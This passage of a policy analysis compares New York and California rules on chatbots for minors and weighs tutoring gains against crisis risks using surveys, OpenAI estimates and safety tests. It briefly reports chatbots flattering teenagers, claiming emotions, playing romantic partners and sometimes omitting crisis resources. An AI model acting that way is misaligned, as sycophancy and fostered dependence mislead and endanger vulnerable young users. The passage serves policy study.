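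New York's law would clearly bar a chatbot from playing a teenager's boyfriend, because such a character claims a personal relationship and human emotions. The law would also apply to ChatGPT's replies when testers posing as teenagers addressed it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. If a new owner reopened Character.AI's open-ended chat to minors, it still couldn't legally offer New York's teenagers a chatbot girlfriend.

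| Product | New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor that praises a student | Must avoid claiming emotions; ordinary praise and the word "tutor" are unclear | Proportionate praise is allowed, and a tutor that can't act as a companion is probably outside the law |
| Homework chatbot that remembers past chats | Can't reuse health or personal matters; unclear for maths mistakes | If the law covers it, memory is off unless a parent changes it, with an exception at 16 and 17 |
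| Romantic character | Barred for minors | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

The ban on fictional humans also affects schoolwork. Read literally, New York's law bars a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history class and answering students' questions about the Civil War, even if every student knows they're talking to software. ChatGPT's answer that its favourite colour was deep blue would count as a personal opinion.

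### Can the attorney general fix the wording?

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, who said that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company unsure what is prohibited may remove far more than lawmakers intended, including questions such as "Are you safe right now?" ChatGPT already asks teenagers in crisis far fewer questions than it used to, and the rule against unprompted emotional questions could discourage such questions further.

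New York's attorney general can issue regulations. These could define flattery as praise that doesn't match the student's work, much as California does, and confirm that a safety question counts as a direct response to a worrying message. But regulations can't easily add an exemption for tutors that the legislature left out. Companies also had only nine weeks between the signing and the law's effective date.

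Supporters have been less concerned about the wording. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His view isn't independent, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with Common Sense Media and the attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), another supporter, counted more than 300 New York mental health practitioners who endorsed the bill.

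### Age checks and lost tutoring

The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would make adults prove their age. The signed law keeps that requirement for anyone who wants the features barred for minors. An age check seems justified to keep 13-year-olds out of romantic role-play, but it's harder to justify asking a 50-year-old for a selfie before a chatbot can give an opinion on their poem.

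*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that gets funding from technology companies, recommends a "child flag" that parents can switch on when setting up a phone. The phone would then signal to apps that the user is a minor, and adults wouldn't have to prove their age. This would protect privacy well, but the flag would be off by default. If parents used it as rarely as they link accounts, most minors would still get the adult version. California's law also uses age information from phones and app stores, but a company that can't establish a user's age this way must use another method or give everyone the child protections.

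The Business Council also warned that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would be hurt most if companies withdrew their tools. The trials in Turkey and Tennessee gave only weak evidence that such tools work well, so the loss might be small, though students with no other help may still benefit from them. An AI tutor can teach without flattering students or claiming to have feelings, so New York could address most of this objection and still keep most of the protection by exempting tools limited to school subjects.

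Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the New York Assembly, defended it by pointing to Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The case supports strong rules on suicide and secrecy, but it is much weaker support for a rule about a maths tutor's opinions.

### Features and free speech

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed. New York's law describes all twelve items as "design features", but it defines nine of them by what the chatbot writes, so a company could argue that the law restricts content rather than design. California's limits on time, notifications and memory look less vulnerable to that challenge because they apply whatever the chatbot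 writes. If a court struck down New York's rule on flattery, the other eleven could survive, because the law allows courts to remove one part at a time.

ITIF also worries that companies facing vague duties will block useful information about mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. California's law partly addresses this by explicitly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. New York's law has no such provision, but it doesn't ban those subjects.

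The think tank supports some rules, such as crisis referrals like those in SB 243. It describes a chatbot "celebrating" a student's A as a positive use of rewards, and contrasts this with a companion that becomes "sad" when the user doesn't log in. But it opposes legal time limits and tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", preferring controls that parents can adjust.

By contrast, *AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, recommends laws that target design features instead of content, with protective defaults and more data for independent researchers. The commission, which advises the state's legislature, acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular features cause emotional harm across the population, but argues that extreme cases justify acting now because companies' voluntary promises haven't been enough. It also wants legislators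 to review each law's effects after passing it, which is sensible because the rules are untested.

ITIF and the Virginia commission disagree most about which chatbots to regulate. ITIF wants separate rules for companions and general-purpose chatbots, so that rules written for companions don't apply to a shop's customer-service bot. The commission considers the distinction unhelpful, since people also confide in chatbots sold for other purposes. Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a law limited to products marketed as companions would not have covered his case. California's definition covers such cases better than New York's or one limited to products marketed as companions, because it depends on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship, whatever the company calls it.

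### The GUARD Act and Australia's codes

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify users' ages and exclude everyone under 18 from AI companions. It was still a proposal when ITIF described it in August 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, that June, which includes crisis-referral rules for chatbots. Since March 2026, industry codes registered with Australia's online safety regulator have required AI companion services to keep minors away from sexually explicit and self-harm material, with age checks where the risk is high. The codes mainly restrict types of content, so they would largely not cover a chatbot that only flatters a teenager.

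## Comparing learning gains with harms at each age

Lawmakers are restricting chatbot features without knowing how many minors those features harm. The best substitutes for that number are surveys of young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis. Together with the learning trials, they suggest small average gains for students and a rare but very serious risk. Most of the gain and most of the risk come from different features, so comparing the gains and harms of each change to a default setting is more useful than comparing the totals.

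### How many young people take a crisis to a chatbot

About one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 (19.2%) had asked an AI chatbot for mental-health advice by November 2025, according to a survey of 1,009 people in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The question covered advice sought when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so the figure includes everyday distress as well as emergencies. About one respondent in 12 asked at least monthly. *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (KPRC Click2Houston, 2026) reports that 5.8% of those who had ever asked did so daily or almost daily, which is roughly 1% of the whole sample.

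The survey included adults, who raise the average. The odds that someone aged 18 to 21 had asked for such advice were 3.65 times the odds for someone aged 12 to 14. In the Pew survey, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which is probably closer to the figure for minors than that average.

The share is rising quickly. A year earlier, the same research team had put it at 13.1%. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) described that figure as unexpectedly high.

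Most users in the newer survey (91.7%) rated the advice as at least somewhat helpful. But McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. The researchers warn that young people may rate the advice highly because chatbots flatter them.

Many more people ask for advice than are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups. These figures cover users of all ages, and OpenAI gives no separate estimate for teenagers.

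A rate of 0.15% is about one user in 670. By September 2026 OpenAI said it had over 1 billion weekly users, so the same rate would be about 1.5 million people a week.

The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI's software has to be set to allow some false alarms to catch most real cases, and the company says small differences in method can change the result a lot. But the 0.15% counts only explicit signs, and OpenAI acknowledged in a later update on its safety work that warning signs can be "spread across messages" in otherwise ordinary conversations.

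The rate for teenagers could also differ from the rate for everyone. It could be higher because about 20% of young people have a diagnosed mental-health condition, according to Common Sense Media (2025), or lower because many teenagers use ChatGPT only for homework.

### Emotional dependence is harder to count

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, again of all ages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its narrow definition covers people who may be attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

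Sam Altman has made the problem sound much bigger by calling emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). Both descriptions could be accurate if Altman was including teenagers who ask ChatGPT about every decision but still see their friends.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. The average is under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours in a row, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A low average can hide some very heavy users, and 2% of 100,000 teenagers is still 2,000. Time is also a crude measure of dependence, because one teenager might spend three hours on a history project while another confides only in ChatGPT for ten minutes every night.

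OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But plenty of conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by showing them to a random half of eligible users and comparing the two groups.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) cites a figure of 8% of teenagers having used a companion chatbot for romantic or flirtatious chats. This is also only a rough indication of dependence, because teenagers who have tried such chats don't necessarily depend on them. The four-week study of adult ChatGPT users is still better evidence on dependence than any of these teenage figures.

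Teenagers may well be more vulnerable than those adults. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advises the Youth AI Safety Institute, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) that feeling understood is especially rewarding at that age. Her explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many teenagers become dependent.

### A worked comparison for 100,000 teenagers

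Suppose 100,000 teenagers who use ChatGPT every week also get maths practice as effective as the Tennessee programme, which raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) a year. A gain of 0.07 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

If the pass mark on a maths test were the median score without the programme, 50,000 of 100,000 students would pass, and the programme would raise that to about 52,800. If the pass mark were low enough that 84% already passed, the programme would add only about 1,600 passes.

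If OpenAI's 0.15% rate applied to these teenagers, 150 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 26% of the cases that called for one. At that rate, it would offer none of these resources to 39 of the 150.

The 26% is probably too high for this purpose, because it also covers depression, eating disorders and other conditions. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, which are closer to what OpenAI counted, ChatGPT missed about 12%. That would leave 18 teenagers without a referral.

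| Outcome among 100,000 teenagers | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Extra students passing at the old median, after a year | 52.8% − 50% | 2,800 |
| Users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning, in a week | 0.15% | 150 |
| Offered no resource, at the rate for all crisis prompts | 150 × 26% | 39 |
| Offered no resource, at the rate for suicide and self-harm prompts | 150 × 12% | 18 |

The 2,800 figure covers a year and the 39 missed referrals cover a week, so comparing them directly doesn't show that the learning gains outweigh the harms. Over a year, the missed referrals would add up to about 2,000, though many would involve the same teenagers, since a crisis can last for months.

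The testers also scored single replies, whereas a teenager in trouble may send dozens of messages. If each reply had an independent 26% chance of omitting a resource, only about three of the 150 would still have no resource after three messages. But the misses probably aren't independent, because a teenager who only hints at suicide may get the same kind of inadequate reply every time.

Test prompts also differ from typical chats. The Institute's testers wrote theirs to probe for failures, and real teenagers may be vaguer or much more direct.

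A missed referral doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the teenager may already know the number or may follow ChatGPT's advice to talk to a trusted adult. A referral doesn't guarantee safety either, as the dispute over Adam Raine's chats shows.

The calculation also leaves out anyone whom ChatGPT helps. Some teenagers who have told nobody else may calm down after talking to it, or call a hotline because it suggested doing so. Nobody has measured how many do, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT helps or harms these 150 teenagers overall.

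The biggest problem is that the learning and the risk come from different products. The Tennessee students gained from scheduled practice on Khan Academy, and its chatbot probably contributed little. They didn't need ChatGPT at home, so the programme should still produce its 2,800 extra passes if OpenAI closed ChatGPT to all 100,000 teenagers.

### What learning each restriction would cost

Removing companion features would reduce measured learning gains very little. None of the tutoring trials relied on a chatbot that claimed to love its users, and the instructions for GPT Tutor in Turkey ruled out role-play. Removing these features could sacrifice other benefits. The AAP lists "a rehearsal space for relationships" among the possible benefits of AI for young adolescents, but a chatbot could provide this without playing a romantic character. The AAP also says some functions may help those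 with autism or limited English.

Removing ready-made answers could increase learning. The 0.18 SD gap between GPT Tutor and GPT Base in Turkey is equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 57th percentile.

Requiring an attempt before showing the answer would still let students check their work. But it wouldn't improve safety much, because a tutor that gives good hints about fractions can still respond badly to a message about suicide.

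Removing all access would reduce learning most where students have nothing to replace the chatbot. The Turkish students did as well with books and notes as with GPT Tutor, while the Nigerian students gained from chatbot sessions when the alternative was no extra lessons. These trials tested school subjects, so their results don't include what teenagers learn by asking ChatGPT about other things that interest them, such as black holes.

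Closing access would prevent harm only among minors who obeyed the rule. It would remove ChatGPT's effect on their underlying troubles, whether good or bad, but not the troubles themselves.

Time limits would reduce learning only slightly, because average use is 15 minutes a day, far below California's two-hour limit. They could help the small group who chat for hours. But a dangerous exchange can take five minutes, so good replies are still necessary with a time limit in place.

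### What experts recommend at each age

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) gives the most specific advice. The AAP's guidance answers a question from a doctor about adolescents under 15. A review in the journal *Pediatrics*, which Contemporary Pediatrics summarized, uses slightly different age groups:

| Adviser | Youngest children | Middle childhood | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
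| Common Sense Media | Up to 5: no chatbots | 6 to 12: limited use alongside a parent | 13 and over: supervised use for homework and creativity; no emotional support before 18 |
| *Pediatrics* review | Up to 5: view AI content together and put human contact first | 6 to 11: discuss it openly and encourage doubt about its answers | 12 and over: set limits, and don't let it replace social life or critical thinking |
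| AAP | Not covered | Not covered | Under 15: avoiding all chatbots is unrealistic; talk about use and choose protective privacy settings |

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, proposed 13 as a minimum age for using generative AI in classrooms in its 2023 guidance.

The advice for young children rests mainly on research on child development. Common Sense Media argues that children under 6 can't fully tell AI from a person, and that they need to struggle with a hard puzzle or a friend who won't share. These claims make sense, but they don't come from a chatbot trial. In the American trials of an AI reading tutor for slightly older children, many never used it without a helper. The trials didn't test whether a helper made it safer.

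The age boundary of 13 matches American privacy law and most companies' minimum ages. Nobody has shown that chatbots become safer or more educational at that age, and the *Pediatrics* review puts the boundary at 12.

Common Sense Media also tells parents that students learn more from tools that give hints than from tools that give answers, citing the earlier edition of the Stanford review. That edition had no causal evidence on students' own use of AI in ordinary American schools. The Turkish trial does support Common Sense Media's claim about chatbots, but parents shouldn't assume that hints will teach better than a textbook.

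More testing supports the advice against using chatbots for emotional support before 18. In 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. The companies had improved their handling of suicidal messages, but the testers still found repeated failures with anxiety, depression, eating disorders and psychosis. The AAP cites a separate evaluation of therapy chatbots used by young people. Experts found them easy to access but poor at therapy and at assessing danger. These tests measure chatbots against good clinical care, so they don't show whether a teenager who can't get that care is better off with a chatbot or with nothing.

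The AAP's main argument against total avoidance is that chatbots are now part of search engines, games and social media, so families can't easily avoid them. That is a good reason for doctors to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep, but it doesn't show that the products are safe.

Parents could find the current advice hard to follow. In June 2026, Common Sense Media approved supervised use of chatbots for homework from age 13. Four months later, Tom Siegel, who runs its Youth AI Safety Institute, said of ChatGPT that "we're recommending that teens don't use it", according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The two recommendations are compatible, since the first covers chatbots in general and the second a single product. But the organisation has also rated Gemini's teenage version "High Risk", and Claude doesn't accept minors, so a parent who wants to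 follow both has few well-known chatbots left.

### Defaults by age, and what they rest on

The next table gives the default that current evidence best supports for each use. "Trial" means a randomized trial compared relevant options, "test" means evaluators posed as young users, and "judgement" covers everything else, including expert opinion.

| Use | Under 13 | 13 to 15 | 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
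| Schoolwork with a guided tutor | Supervised (judgement) | Restricted to the subject (trial) | Restricted to the subject (trial) |
| Finished answers before an attempt | Closed (judgement) | Closed (trial) | Closed (trial) |
| Companion chat and romantic role-play | Closed (judgement) | Closed (test) | Closed (test) |
| Questions about health and feelings | Supervised (test) | Restricted, with referrals to help (test) | Restricted, with more privacy from parents (judgement) |

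Entries labelled "trial" can still be uncertain. The entries on answers depend heavily on a trial at one Turkish school, which didn't compare different ages. The evidence for children under 13 is weaker still. Their only "test" entry is based on a finding that Google's AI search features mishandled questions about mental-health crises on child accounts. That finding supports having an adult present only if the adult would handle such questions better.

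The two teenage columns are nearly identical because so little evidence separates them. The Youth AI Safety Institute couldn't detect a difference between how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so its tests can't show what a version designed for older teenagers would do. A 17-year-old probably needs more privacy than a 13-year-old when asking about contraception, but that belief rests on ordinary views about growing up, and companies shouldn't present it as a finding about AI.

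### The case for closing access until companies show it is safe

Fowler, who writes for the Youth AI Safety Institute, wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it can show that its protections for teenagers work. One of his main reasons is that these protections can give parents false confidence. A parent who has linked accounts and expects an alert may watch less closely than a parent who was never promised one.

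The test results strengthen this argument. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that ChatGPT fell below the 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms that have one. The Institute justifies this high mark by arguing that a potentially fatal miss calls for "vigilance rather than precision".

Wrongly banning chatbots would also do much less harm than wrongly allowing them. An unnecessary ban would take away a year of chatbot use that might have raised a 14-year-old's maths scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and she can catch up later. If open access contributes to a suicide, the harm is irreversible. Companies also have the chat records and money to test their products, and a ban would give them a strong reason to do it quickly.

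Most people would accept a one-year ban that lowered maths scores by 0.07 SD among 100,000 teenagers if it prevented one death among them. But nobody knows whether the ban would prevent one death, prevent none, or cause one by cutting off someone who had no other help.

The result depends on what teenagers would do instead. Some would talk to a friend or parent, as supporters of a ban hope. Others would give a false birth date or move to a chatbot with weaker limits.

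A total ban is also an overly broad way to fix bad crisis replies, since it removes help with algebra. A ban "until it's safe" needs a standard that a company could meet. The 95% mark is a reasonable start for clear disclosures, but without comparable marks for friend-like behavior and long conversations, a temporary ban could last indefinitely.

The case for closing access is much stronger for companion chat, because no learning gains from it have been measured. It is also fairly strong for children under 13 using a general-purpose chatbot alone, because there is so little evidence that they benefit.

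### The case for open access

Supporters of open access can argue that restrictions would do the most harm to the students with the least help. Human tutors produce bigger gains than practice software but cost far more. A 16-year-old whose family can't afford a tutor, and whose parents never learned algebra, may have no help other than a chatbot.

The same applies outside lessons. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes a College Planner that the company is adding to ChatGPT for Teens, meant to help with application deadlines and financial aid. Wealthier families can pay a consultant for that help. Emotional support is scarce too. The share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice was close to the share of adolescents who get professional counselling (19.8%), though KPRC Click2Houston notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

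OpenAI argues that teenagers should learn to use AI before adulthood. This argument is strongest for 17-year-olds, who will have full adult access within a year.

These are good arguments for access but weaker ones for an open default. A student without a tutor needs explanations and feedback on her work, and a restricted chatbot can provide both. If the chatbot writes her essay instead, she misses the help that a richer classmate gets from a tutor, who notices when a student doesn't understand the book.

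Leaving AI use up to each student may even widen the gap, since the children who used the AI reading tutor without a helper were more likely to be high achievers. The gains in Nigeria and Tennessee both came from scheduled sessions with staff in the room. People worried about unequal tutoring should therefore want schools to fund regular practice, which a chatbot on a teenager's phone doesn't replace.

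The argument from emotional support is harder to answer, because some teenagers can't safely talk to their parents and can't get an appointment with anyone else. Users' high ratings don't prove that a chatbot's advice is good, but one that refuses to discuss feelings, or automatically alerts an abusive father, could leave these teenagers worse off than an unrestricted one. A restricted default has to let them explain what is wrong and offer them a way to reach help outside the home.
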